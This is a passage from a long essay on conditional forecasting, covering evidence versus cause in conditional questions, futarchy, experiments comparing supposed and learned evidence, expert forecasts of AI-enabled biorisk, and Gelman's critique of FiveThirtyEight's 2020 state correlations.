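| No disaster, no treaty | 0.76 | 1% | 0.00760 |

The risk given the treaty is (0.00720 + 0.00024) / 0.16 = 4.65%. Without the treaty it is (0.00800 + 0.00760) / 0.84 = 1.86%. The risk is therefore 2.8 points higher with the treaty, although the treaty lowers the risk both in worlds that have had a disaster and in worlds that have not. This happens because three quarters of the worlds with a treaty have had a disaster, compared with fewer than a tenth of the worlds without one. If the treaty did nothing, the forecast given the treaty would be 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 1% = 7.75%. News of the treaty therefore raises the forecast by 5.9 points because it is evidence of a disaster, and the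 treaty's own effect lowers it by 3.1 points.

To find the treaty's effect, one has to imagine that it comes into force, or fails to, regardless of whether there has been a disaster. Statisticians write this as do(C), to distinguish bringing C about from observing it. With D for the disaster, the two calculations are:

P(U given C) = P(D given C)·P(U given C and D) + P(no D given C)·P(U given C and no D)

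P(U given do(C)) = P(D)·P(U given C and D) + P(no D)·P(U given C and no D)

The two calculations differ only in their weights. The first uses a weight of 0.75 for the disaster, because the treaty is evidence that the disaster happened. The second keeps the original 0.2, because imposing a treaty can't make an earlier disaster more likely. The second calculation gives a risk of 1.68% with the treaty and 2.8% without it.

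The 4.65% is still a correct forecast. Someone who hears only that states have adopted the treaty should raise her overall forecast from 2.3% to 4.65%. But someone who already knows whether the disaster has happened should lower hers after hearing the same news.

Real forecasts have the same ambiguity. In 2022, traders on a play-money market put the chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and related prices implied 5.4% if it did not. Clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft could explain the difference. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight points out another possible explanation, which is that a declaration would reveal aggressive leaders, who might also send tanks. Dynomight thinks the first explanation is probably right, but the prices alone aren't enough to establish that. The outcome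 can also influence the event. If rising emissions frighten voters into demanding a climate treaty, the treaty will be a sign of higher emissions even if it has no effect on them.

### Holding all else equal

Molly Hickman, a forecaster who has worked on such questions at the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that people who are told to hold all else equal to solve this problem are hardly forecasting any more. When participants in the Institute's projects suppose that some policy is in place by a given year, they sensibly ask what sort of world would have adopted it, and that world may be very unlike the one they expect. Telling them to ignore this means asking about a world in which only the policy changes. Such a world can't come about, so nobody will ever be able to score the answer.

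This is a good argument against the literal instruction. But a question about the treaty's effects only requires holding fixed what the treaty could not have influenced, while allowing its consequences to follow. Answers to that question can still be scored.

One way to isolate the treaty's effect is to put the common cause into the condition. The forecaster gives the risk for each of the four worlds in the table, and the forecast for the world that occurs will count. Comparing 6% with 10%, or 0.6% with 1%, shows the treaty's effect directly. Dynomight describes this method but dislikes it, because the condition must include every cause that the treaty and the catastrophe share, and nothing that the treaty influences. For example, if a severe disaster makes both the treaty and the catastrophe more likely than a mild one does, the comparison among worlds with a disaster is still biased. And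 if the condition also fixes how many laboratories work on the technology, it may hide the effect the treaty has by changing that number.

The other way is to let chance decide. If a coin toss determines whether the treaty takes effect, the treaty is no longer a sign of disaster, and p1 and p0 become 1.68% and 2.8%. Dynomight suggests a version that leaves fewer decisions to chance. The decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, she refunds all bets and decides as she likes. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and she tosses a coin to decide. Forecasters then have a reason to predict effects, while only one decision in 20 depends on luck. Sometimes an outcome is partly random without a coin toss. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed election markets whose bets count only if the vote is nearly tied. Even then, a close result may have consequences of its own, such as riots.

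States won't decide on treaties by lottery, so part of Hickman's objection still holds. A forecast conditional on an imaginary lottery has a clear meaning, but it will usually go unscored.

### Conditional pairs and the branch that nobody scores

Metaculus also leaves half of its ordinary conditional forecasts unscored, because only one branch of each pair occurs. A conditional pair joins two existing yes-or-no questions, called the parent and the child. Metaculus' *FAQ* gives the example of "Will it rain today?" and "Will it rain tomorrow?" If it rains today, the platform annuls the forecast for tomorrow that assumed no rain today. Metaculus later allowed child questions with numbers or dates as answers.

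In the rain example, rain today is mainly evidence that rain tomorrow is more likely, because the same weather system can bring both. When Metaculus launched the feature, it said that a good pair might be a cause and its effect, or two outcomes with a common cause. Ought hoped that its *Conditional series*, an earlier set of paired questions on the platform, would inform decisions, but it conceded that it is difficult to tell where the causality comes from.

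The forecast for the branch that does not occur is annulled, so no score measures the gap between the two forecasts in a pair. Over many pairs, a platform can check whether events that forecasters put at 60% happened about 60% of the time in the branches that occurred. A good result would show that the forecasts were sound as evidence, but the result would be just as good if none of the conditions had any effect on the outcomes.

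Annulment also weakens the incentive to think hard about unlikely conditions. An honest answer is still the best one if the forecaster can't influence the condition, but the expected penalty for a careless answer shrinks in proportion to q, the condition's probability. Suppose an hour's research would lead her to 60%, but she skips it and copies her overall forecast of 30%. With a logarithmic score, this lowers her score by an average of 0.277 bits if the condition occurs. The expected loss is therefore 0.055 bits if the condition has a 20% chance, and 0.003 bits if it has a 1% chance, which is too little to persuade most people to do the research.

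Fees make this worse in betting markets. In 2024, traders on Manifold, a play-money platform, bet on whether Kamala Harris would win the presidency given each possible running mate. Manifold refunded bets on the people she did not choose but kept its fees, so anyone sure she wouldn't pick Gretchen Whitmer could only lose by correcting Whitmer's price. *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage* describes how one trader moved that price from 38% to 44%, which matched Harris's overall odds at the time. The trader used play money worth at most 20 cents and expected to lose less than half a cent of it. Manifold's politics newsletter then spent four paragraphs on Whitmer and cited her price as evidence that she was a serious option.

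*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested a way to reward forecasts that no event will settle, which is to ask forecasters to predict what other forecasters will say. On questions that did have answers, people randomly assigned to this method were as accurate as people scored on the outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group. The method could give the annulled branch a score, but it rewards agreement, so it wouldn't correct a mistake that everyone makes, such as treating the treaty as a cause of catastrophe.

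### The dispute over choosing policies by conditional markets

In 1996, Hanson first proposed using conditional markets to make decisions, and in *My Best Idea* (2026) he still ranked this above all his other ideas. He calls it futarchy when governments use it. A board could, for instance, open one market on the company's share price if it dismisses the chief executive and another on the price if it keeps him. It would then choose the option with the higher price and cancel the bets in the other market. The proposal is attractive because speculative markets are good at gathering scattered information.

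In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight objects that the board needs to know what a dismissal would cause, but the prices reflect only what it would be a sign of. Suppose traders have heard that the chair hates the chief executive and might wreck the company to hurt him. A dismissal would tend to confirm the rumour, so the share price given a dismissal will be low even if the chief executive manages the company badly. Asking about a dismissal next week and the share price in six months helps, because a later fall in the price can't cause an earlier dismissal, but the chair's grudge could still cause both. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same point earlier, with an example in which the fate of North Korea's leader affects both an American election and the risk of a nuclear attack.

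Dynomight argues, with an example of two coins, that the problem would remain even if the board promised to obey the market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it is the heads version. When trading closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds bets on the other coin. If traders expect to learn which version B is before the close, they should pay nearly $1 for it now, since they get their money back if it is the tails version. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and, a day before the close, revealed which version B was. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders bid B far above A, although the prices were right by the end.

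In another version, the error lasts until the decision. Each day there is a one-in-30 chance that the organiser closes the market and a one-in-30 chance that she reveals B, so the two are equally likely to come first. Out of 100 such markets, 50 close before the reveal, and the organiser flips B in all of them if its price is higher. In the other 50 she flips B only when it is the heads version, which is 29.5 times on average. So she flips B 79.5 times and gets 59 heads, which makes its fair price 74 cents. The market therefore leads her to choose the worse coin. B's chance of heads is only one percentage point lower than A's here, but by the same arithmetic a trick coin with a 45% chance of heads would trade at 62 cents and still be priced above coin A.

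Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can fix this while the organiser cancels every bet below some threshold price. Two traders may agree on everything that would happen above the threshold but disagree about what the action would do below it. Both will pay the same price, because no payout depends on their disagreement.

Hanson accepts the coin examples and agrees that it would be a mistake to base decisions on such prices. The problem arises, he says, because information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. If no information arrives in between and the decision-maker knows no more than the traders, the decision reveals nothing new, so the conditional forecast is also the forecast of the effect. He would therefore let insiders trade and announce each decision just before making it. When the timing is uncertain, he would open a market before each possible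 decision, with waiting as an extra option. Coin B would then be worth 59 cents again. In *Decision Selection Bias* he constructs a worst case, in which prices favour keeping a chief executive whom the board should dismiss, and argues from a range of similar diagrams that such errors are rare. The diagrams show how unusual the pattern of payoffs must be for these errors to occur, but not how often boards know more than traders.

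He also suggests that governments randomly reject about 5% of the changes they would otherwise adopt. A reader asks in a comment on the essay whether the market would have to be conditional on the random rejection. The treaty example suggests that it would. Ordinary failures to agree would outnumber random rejections by about a hundred to one, so the forecast given "no treaty" would stay near 1.9%. The forecast given "states agreed, but the treaty was randomly rejected" would be 7.75%, and comparing that with 4.65% gives the right answer.

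Even with Hanson's timing, a trader may gain by lying. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that if the organiser always picks the best-looking action, no scoring rule reliably rewards honesty. For example, the market might give plan X a 60% chance of success and plan Y 20%, while the last trader knows that Y's true chance is 50%. If she reports 50%, the organiser chooses X and cancels her bet on Y, so she gains nothing. If she reports 61%, the organiser chooses Y, and she expects to gain about 0.29 bits because 61% is much closer to the truth than 20%.

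The standard solution is to give every action some chance of being chosen and pay experts more when an unlikely one is chosen. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) notes that this is hard to apply to loans or construction projects. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on a proxy that is related to the outcome and that the organiser can observe whatever she decides. This avoids random decisions, but only if she can find a good proxy.

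Hanson and Dynomight agree about the coins but disagree about how often a real decision can meet Hanson's conditions. A firm choosing between two products could come close, because it controls the timing and can let its managers trade. A treaty could not, because negotiators won't trade on what they know and a disaster may strike between the forecast and the signing. Conditional questions on forecasting platforms have the same weakness, since other people decide whether the condition is met, often years later. Dynomight wants more conditional markets but would treat their prices as sceptically as any other correlation.

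### Wording the condition

Small changes in the wording of a condition produce very different answers, even from a forecaster whose beliefs stay the same:

| Condition | Risk with treaty | Risk without | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| States adopt the treaty, or they don't | 4.65% | 1.86% | What to believe on hearing the news |
| After a disaster, states adopt the treaty, or they don't | 6% | 10% | The effect after a disaster |
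| States agree on the treaty, and a lottery upholds it or strikes it down | 4.65% | 7.75% | The effect where states would adopt it |
| A lottery imposes or blocks the treaty, whatever has happened | 1.68% | 2.8% | The average effect |

When a condition only names the event, such as "if states adopt the treaty by 2040", the forecast treats the event as evidence about the outcome. This wording suits deciding which events to watch and how far to revise a forecast when they happen. A question about the event's effects must either hold the common causes of the event and the outcome fixed, whether or not the event happens, or say that the event happens for a reason unrelated to the outcome, such as a lottery. It should also count only outcomes that come after the event. Adding "all else equal" meets none of these requirements. The same choice between asking about evidence and asking about effects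 arises for forecasts conditional on an AI slowdown, which could itself follow a disaster.

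## Whether people revise as they said they would

A forecaster who gives the bridge a 60% chance if the budget passes is in effect promising to say 60% once it has passed. This is the rule of conditionalization again. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) examine the psychological question of whether supposing C changes people's forecasts as much as learning C does.

A forecaster who breaks the rule in a predictable way can lose money. Suppose an acquaintance knows that she will really go to 70% if the budget passes. Today he pays her $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the bridge opens in time, with a refund if the budget fails. If the budget passes, he sells the ticket back to her for $70 and gains $10 at her expense. If it fails, he gets his $60 back.

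The rule also matters to anyone who ranks events by how much they would change a forecast, because p1 and p0 nearly always come from people who are only supposing an outcome. The value of information grows roughly with the square of the gap between p1 and p0, so if supposing makes the gap a fifth too small, the value comes out about 36% too low.

### Supposing and learning in experiments

Zhao and colleagues first tested the rule with cards. Forty Princeton undergraduates each looked briefly through five decks of 20 cards. Every card showed a dog or a duck, and a green or a yellow square. The student then drew a card face down. Half the students saw one part of it, say the dog, and gave the probability that the square was green. The other half saw nothing and gave the probability that the square was green supposing that the animal was a dog. In one deck, five of the eleven dog cards had a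 green square, so the right answer for both groups was about 45%.

The students who saw part of the card missed the right answer by 9 points on average, and those who only supposed it missed by 16. In a second experiment, with 40 new students and more lopsided decks, the errors were 13 and 21 points. In both experiments, the student who saw part of the card was more accurate in 16 of 20 matched pairs. The students who only supposed it gave answers that were no higher or lower on average than the others' but followed the decks less closely.

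A third experiment, with 60 students, used the 1992 American presidential election. Learners watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won a particular swing state, and then estimated the chance that he got the same result in a second state. Supposers answered the same question without seeing any result, and a control group estimated his chances in the second state without considering the first.

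| Group | Average probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the first result | 64% | 0.18 |
| Supposed the first result | 53% | 0.25 |
| Control | 51% | 0.29 |

Supposing a win or a loss in one state hardly changed anyone's forecasts. The people who did so had a squared error of 0.25, the same as someone who answers 50% every time. People who learned a result also gave higher probabilities to pairs of states that had gone the same way (72%) than to pairs that hadn't (50%), while those who only supposed one gave the two kinds of pairs similar probabilities (55% and 48%).

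Zhao and colleagues suggest a "deficit of imagination" as the cause. Someone who supposes that lions are roaming her neighbourhood would struggle to work out what else she would believe if she really found them there. This is plausible, but the election experiment probably overstates the effect. Learners saw a real result in each of the five rounds, so by the last round they knew five results and their counterparts knew none. Some of the learners' advantage may therefore come from this extra evidence. The card experiments avoid this problem because each deck was separate.

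In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) ran a larger test with 450 people online, who could earn a bonus for accurate answers. A computer picked one of two bags with equal probability and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many blue and orange balls each bag held, and estimated the probability that the ball came from bag A. One group answered after seeing the ball. A second answered before seeing it, for one colour only ("if the ball is blue"), and a third answered before seeing it for both colours on the same screen.

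| When they answered | Average error, in points | Exponent on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the ball | 7.2 | 0.76 |
| Beforehand, for both colours | 9.6 | 0.70 |
| Beforehand, for one colour | 11.2 | 0.63 |

The exponent measures how strongly people responded to the evidence. They in effect raised the colour's likelihood ratio to this power before multiplying their odds by it. An exponent of 1 is correct, and a lower one means that they moved too little. If the odds start even and a colour is four times as likely to come from bag A as from bag B, the right answer is 80%, while the three exponents alone would give 74%, 73% and 71%. People who had seen the ball moved too little, and people who imagined a single colour moved even less. The group that answered for both colours had a larger average error than people who had seen the ball, and a lower exponent, but only the difference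 in error was statistically significant.

Before collecting the data, the researchers asked 38 academic economists whether answering for both colours in advance would make people more or less accurate. Most (61%) expected no difference, 37% expected an improvement, and only one expected the loss of accuracy that occurred.

Conditional pairs on Metaculus resemble the task with both colours because the forecaster fills in both branches. In the experiment, comparing the branches removed the harm of supposing when the two colours were equally strong evidence in opposite directions, but it did not help when one colour was stronger evidence. Participants tended to treat unequal evidence as equal. For most real conditions, the two outcomes are unequally strong evidence. In the bridge example, a successful vote multiplies the odds on the bridge by 3.5, while a failed vote divides them by only about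 1.5. A forecaster who treats the two outcomes as equally strong evidence will overreact to the failure or underreact to the success.

Theorists have tried to explain what people miss when they suppose that something is true rather than learn it. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) describes a person who updates only some of the beliefs that a new piece of information bears on, and who may update fewer for a hypothetical than for a fact. She might suppose that the budget passes and conclude that the contractor gets paid, but not consider what the vote implies about the government's majority. In the model of *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (2020), learning that an event has occurred always improves a person's reasoning about the possibilities that remain. For example, precipitation could be rain or snow, but someone who learns that it is freezing can see that it would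 be snow.

Real news can also please or disappoint people in a way that hypothetical news does not. In an experiment by Kozakiewicz, people took an IQ test and received an imprecise signal of how well they had done, while a control group took the same test and reported what they would believe after each possible signal. Those who received real feedback responded markedly differently to good and bad news. Pleasure or disappointment can't explain the results with the bags, since nobody minds which bag a ball comes from, but it could affect people who have argued for years about whether a technology is dangerous.

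### Psychologists who predicted their own revisions

All these experiments compare different people, so they can't show whether any one person revised as they had said they would. *Pscyologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beleifs After Replication Evidence* [sic] (McDiarmid, 2021) followed the same people over time. The 1,096 participants were psychologists, from graduate students upwards. Each read summaries of up to three published findings that large projects were about to test again, and estimated the probability that each effect was more than trivially small. A randomly chosen group also read the plan for the new test and said how they would revise their estimates after each of six possible results. Between 12 and 18 months later, participants read the real result and answered again, without a reminder of their earlier estimates.

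The real results usually fell between two of the six hypothetical ones, so McDiarmid got the prediction by interpolating linearly between the two nearest answers. He sorted the cases by whether a Bayesian who trusted the new test would have become less or more confident in the effect.

| Average probability that the effect is real | Confidence should fall | Confidence should rise |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new test | 63% | 68% |
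| Predicted for the result that occurred | 31% | 70% |
| After reading the result | 28% | 80% |
| Bayesian model | 5% | 97% |

People resisted real evidence less than they had predicted, the opposite of what McDiarmid had expected. When the result was disappointing, their forecasts ended up within about three points of their predictions. When it was encouraging, their forecasts rose by 12 points, though they had predicted almost no rise.

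The straight line may have produced some of this difference. Suppose a psychologist would expect to be at 50% after a new effect of 0.2, 85% after one of 0.4 and 95% after one of 0.6, on the usual standardised scale. A straight line between the first and last of these gives 72.5% for an effect of 0.4, so if she then says 85%, she appears to have overshot by 12.5 points even though she revised as she would have predicted. Her curve would probably bend the other way among small effects, and the line would again make her revision look larger than she had predicted. The safer conclusion is that the psychologists revised at least about as much as they had said they would.

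They still revised much less than the Bayesian model. The model makes no allowance for doubts about the new test, and a psychologist may have good reason to have some. But the shortfall persisted among people who gave the new test the highest quality rating and saw only minor differences from the original. After disappointing results, their average estimate was 17%, compared with 4% in the model. So a person can revise as she said she would and still respond too weakly to the evidence, if her conditional forecast was too cautious.

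### A condition that came true early

Experts on biological risk had an opportunity in 2025 to revise their forecasts as they had said they would. That July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached various capabilities by the first quarter of 2026.

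| Supposition | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to produce a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. The safeguards in the last row are measures against "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and a legal duty on suppliers to check their customers and orders. The median expert thought the two together would remove most of the added risk.

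Most of the experts expected AI to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040. According to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to succeed on the troubleshooting test after 2030. But when the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested teams of virologists, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025.

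The experts' two numbers are consistent with their late dates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% given the condition can give the condition at most a 20% chance, because 0.2 × 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. This is only a rough check, since the two medians need not come from the same person. If the experts had revised as they said they would, their median forecast would have risen about fivefold once they heard of o3's result.

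The experts could reasonably raise their forecast past 1.5% or stop short of it. AI passed the test about a year before the date in the supposition, which suggests that it will be more capable by 2028 than they had imagined. However, a machine may pass a test far earlier than anyone expected because the test requires less capability than people thought. A second survey of the same 68 people would show how they weighed these points, but the Institute's summary of the study doesn't mention one.

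### The laboratory trial and the second survey

The Institute's next study did return to the same people. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, was running a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. It gave 153 participants eight weeks to complete three core tasks with minimal instructions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group would finish all three tasks.

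| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical respondent expected language models to more than double the success rate, but in the trial they made no significant difference. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, though with only 17 virologists the comparison between groups is noisy. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that the trial was underpowered, possibly because the tasks proved much harder for novices than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. Only about nine people succeeded across the trial's two arms, so it is weak evidence against a moderate benefit.

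Before they heard the results, the 77 respondents also estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, the same as the experts' baseline in the July study, even though they answered after o3 had matched the virologists and the definition was slightly broader. If people in the field had revised as the July experts said they would, a median nearer 1.5% would have been more likely. This is only weak evidence, because the samples differ and some respondents may not have known about o3's result.

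Three months later, 65 of the 77 took a second survey after learning how the trial had turned out. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, six lowered their estimate, eight kept it and one raised it, and the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The fall does not by itself show incoherence, because conservation of expected evidence rules out only revisions that forecasters could have foreseen, and this result surprised most of them.

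Active Site had wanted respondents to record in advance how different results would change their view of the risk, which is needed to check whether they revised as they said they would. But Parry and colleagues report no comparison of each person's advance answer with her later revision, and the counts can't replace one. A respondent who said beforehand that no result would change her estimate, and another who said that a result like this would halve hers but then left it alone, would both be counted among the 30 who made no change, though only the first did as she had said.

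Parry and colleagues report conditional answers only about a future trial. Respondents imagined a repeat in 2026 with newer models and estimated the risk of an outbreak for several possible success rates among novices using those models.

| Success rate with language models in the repeat | Median outbreak risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Moving down this scale from 25% to 5% cuts the median risk by more than half. The real trial found 5.2% where the median respondent had expected 27%, a gap of about the same size, but that result cut the median risk by only a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%. This might suggest that people responded less to the real result than to an imagined one, the opposite of what happened with the cards and the bags. The evidence is weak, because the scale concerns newer models and so didn't record how people expected to respond to the 2025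 trial. A group's median can also shift for reasons unrelated to any one person's consistency. And people tend to state such small risks in round numbers, so a fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is a single step.

Respondents did not expect success rates to reach the higher figures soon. After learning the results, they predicted a median success rate with language models of 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

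### Good reasons to depart from the earlier answer

A revision that differs from the conditional forecast breaks the rule only if the person learned C and nothing else, which is unlikely over three months. Suppose a respondent had said that a 5% success rate would halve her estimate of the risk, from 0.3% to 0.15%. She then also reads about more capable models and concludes, separately, that the risk is 1.4 times as high as she had thought. Her new estimate should be half of 0.42%, or 0.21%. She appears to have made only 60% of the revision she forecast, even though she halved her estimate in response to C as she had said she would.

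*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which came out in the same month as the trial's paper, tested novices on computer-based biology problems for up to 13 hours. Language models helped the novices substantially, and novices using them did better than experts on several benchmarks. Someone who read both papers could reasonably lower her estimate by less than she had said she would, or even raise it. Similarly, McDiarmid's psychologists had more than a year to hear about other failed and successful replications.

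The result may also not match any condition that the forecaster considered. If a success rate falls between two stated ones, the forecaster can interpolate by assuming a straight line, but a result usually has more than one dimension. The condition "Five per cent of novices with language models succeed" leaves out how many succeed without them. If the other group had reached 20%, the trial would suggest that the models were a hindrance. With both groups near 6%, it suggests that the work was too hard for nearly all the novices, with or without help. That is reassuring about novices, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI would help people with more skill. The trial's paper cautions against treating its results as an estimate of the worst case.

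By the second survey, the respondents had seen each other's estimates as well as the trial's results, and Parry and colleagues think both helped to narrow the range of opinion. At the start, a quarter of respondents put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter put it at 1% or higher. Someone at 1% who learns that the median is 0.3% may well lower their estimate whatever the trial found, and someone at 0.005% may raise theirs. Some of the 26 reductions and nine increases could therefore be responses to the other respondents' estimates.

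A control group would help to separate these influences. A future survey could ask all forecasters in advance for the risk under several pairs of success rates, then show the trial's results to a random half. Nobody would see the other forecasters' estimates until the end. Researchers could use the half that didn't see the results to measure how much ordinary news changed forecasts over the same months. They could subtract that change from the other half's revisions to estimate the trial's effect, then compare it with what those forecasters had said they would do.

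## Finding hidden assumptions by conditioning on an unlikely result

People usually state conditional forecasts one at a time, but a computer model that simulates many events together implies a conditional forecast for every combination of them. Its builders may never have looked at most of these forecasts. Anyone with the simulations can pick out the runs in which an unlikely event happened and see what else happened in them. This sometimes reveals an assumption that nobody meant to make.

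Conditioning on an unlikely result works because forecasters can agree on the probability of each event and still disagree about how the events are linked, as the two bridge forecasters did. Suppose two forecasters each give a candidate a 10% chance of an upset win in state X and a 10% chance in state Y. The first thinks the two races are unrelated, so she puts the chance of winning both at 1%. The second thinks a national swing would probably produce both upsets, and puts it at 8%. If the candidate wins X, the first forecaster gives him a 10% chance in Y and the second gives him 80%. If he loses X, the first still gives him 10% and the second gives him 2.2%. Their forecasts for Y are 70 percentage points apart if he wins X but only about 8 points apart if he loses, so conditioning on the unlikely win shows their disagreement more clearly.

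### A Trump win in New Jersey

In an American presidential election, nearly every state gives all its Electoral College votes to the candidate who wins there, and a majority of those votes wins the presidency. Forecasters therefore simulate all the states together. In 2020, FiveThirtyEight, a website led by Nate Silver, and *The Economist* each published 40,000 simulations of the race between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

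Andrew Gelman, a statistician who helped build the Economist's model, examined FiveThirtyEight's competing model in *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020). He had already noticed strange maps on FiveThirtyEight's site, including one in which Trump won New Jersey, a safe Democratic state, and lost every other state. When a reader pointed him to the file of simulations, he compared the simulations in which Trump won a given state with those in which Trump lost it.

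| Trump wins or loses | Other state | His chance there if he loses the first | If he wins the first | Correlation | Chance implied by the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Pennsylvania | 6% | 61% | 0.81 | 58% |
| New Jersey | Pennsylvania | 13% | 39% | 0.43 | 51% |
| New Jersey | Alaska | 80% | 58% | 0.03 | 82% |
| Washington | Mississippi | 90% | 31% | −0.42 | 57% |

The correlation measures how closely Trump's vote shares in two states move together across the runs, from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (exactly together). Gelman computed everything except the last column, which gives Trump's approximate chance of winning the second state if he wins the first, assuming the two vote shares follow a joint bell curve with that correlation.

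The results for Wisconsin and Pennsylvania look reasonable, though Gelman thought that a Republican who carried New Jersey would be almost certain to win Pennsylvania too, since it was a competitive state. He found it even stranger that winning New Jersey would hurt Trump's chances in Alaska, or that winning Washington would make him the underdog in Mississippi.

The last column shows that the correlations alone would have understated the problem. They predict the Wisconsin result well, but in the other three rows Trump does 12 to 26 points worse than they imply. In the extreme runs, the states moved together less than they did overall, or moved further in opposite directions.

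### How weak correlations widen the state forecasts

Gelman first suspected that FiveThirtyEight was adding a separate error to each state, with "fat tails", which make very large errors more common than under a bell curve. After seeing the file, he thought this was only part of the explanation, because many of the correlations were low to begin with. One of his readers calculated that about 9% of the correlations between states were negative. FlowingData's *Comparing correlation in the FiveThirtyEight and Economist election forecasts* (2020) reported Adam Pearce's finding that the two models mostly agreed about correlations. The main exceptions involved two clusters of states, one with California, Vermont and Washington and the other with Louisiana, Mississippi, North Dakota and Kentucky.

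Low correlations have a side effect. Errors in the state forecasts partly cancel out in the national total, and they cancel more when they are weakly correlated. For n equally large states whose errors all have standard deviation s (roughly, their typical size) and correlation r,

national standard deviation = s · √(r + (1 − r)/n)

Suppose a modeller with 50 such states wants a national standard deviation of 2.5 points. Each state then needs a standard deviation of 2.8 points if r is 0.8, or 4.5 points if r is 0.3. A candidate forecast to get 40% of the vote in a state needs a 10-point error in his favour to win it. If errors follow a bell curve, his chance is about one in 6,000 when r is 0.8 and one in 80 when r is 0.3. This is how Gelman explains the surprisingly high chances that FiveThirtyEight gave to upsets in safe states, such as 2% for Biden in Alabama.

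Both versions of this model have the same national uncertainty, so they would give similar chances of winning the presidency, and someone who looked only at those chances couldn't tell the versions apart. The real models seem to have behaved similarly. *Digging into election models* (2020) plotted Biden's chance of winning against his national lead in the simulations. Both models gave him about an even chance with a lead of three points and about 80% with a lead of four. FiveThirtyEight gave Biden a lower overall chance mainly because its model allowed for a wider range of national results. The comparison was only by eye, but it suggests that the odd correlations had little effect on the overall chance of winning.

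Leaving out correlations can change a forecast a lot. *The Comovement of Voter Preferences* describes a model of the 2024 election by Chernov, Elenev and Song. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the model gave Trump a 72.6% chance of winning, but would have given him almost 90% if it had treated the states as unrelated. A candidate with small leads in several close states is much safer if the errors in those states are unlikely to all go against him at once.

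One of Gelman's readers suggested that the negative correlations might come from the way FiveThirtyEight handled longitude. According to FiveThirtyEight's description of its method, which the reader quoted, it drew random errors linked to characteristics of the states, such as race, religion, education, latitude and longitude. In one simulation, for instance, Trump might do surprisingly well with Hispanic voters and so gain in every state with many of them. An error linked to longitude could help Trump in the east and hurt him in the west, which would fit the negative correlation between New Jersey and Alaska.

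*Digging into election models* tentatively offers another explanation. If the model first picks a national error and then makes the state errors add up to it, a gain in one state requires losses elsewhere. This constraint alone is too weak to produce a correlation of −0.42. Among 50 similar states with a fixed total, the correlation between any two would be −1/49, or about −0.02. FiveThirtyEight kept its code secret, so outsiders could not test either explanation.

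### Whether a huge upset would be local

Silver replied that the correlations came from detailed data and that the Economist's team had misunderstood his model because they hadn't read the methodology. He agreed that looking at extreme cases was important, but called their complaints "more debatable than wrong" and thought his approach was "directionally" right. Gelman objected that the model got the direction wrong for Alaska, because a Trump win in New Jersey should raise his chance of winning Alaska. In the reply as Gelman quotes it, Silver doesn't mention Alaska.

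Several of Gelman's readers defended the weak link between New Jersey and Pennsylvania. They argued that national swings are limited in size, so an upset far outside the usual range probably has a local cause, such as a scandal or a failure of the state's polls. This view is coherent, because if very large errors are common within single states but rare nationally, then the bigger the surprise in New Jersey, the more of it a forecaster should attribute to local causes.

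A purely local upset, though, would leave Trump's chance in Alaska at 80%. The fall to 58% could make sense if such a shocking result discredited the whole model, because every forecast should then move towards 50%. But that wouldn't explain Mississippi, where Trump's chance falls well past 50%, to 31%.

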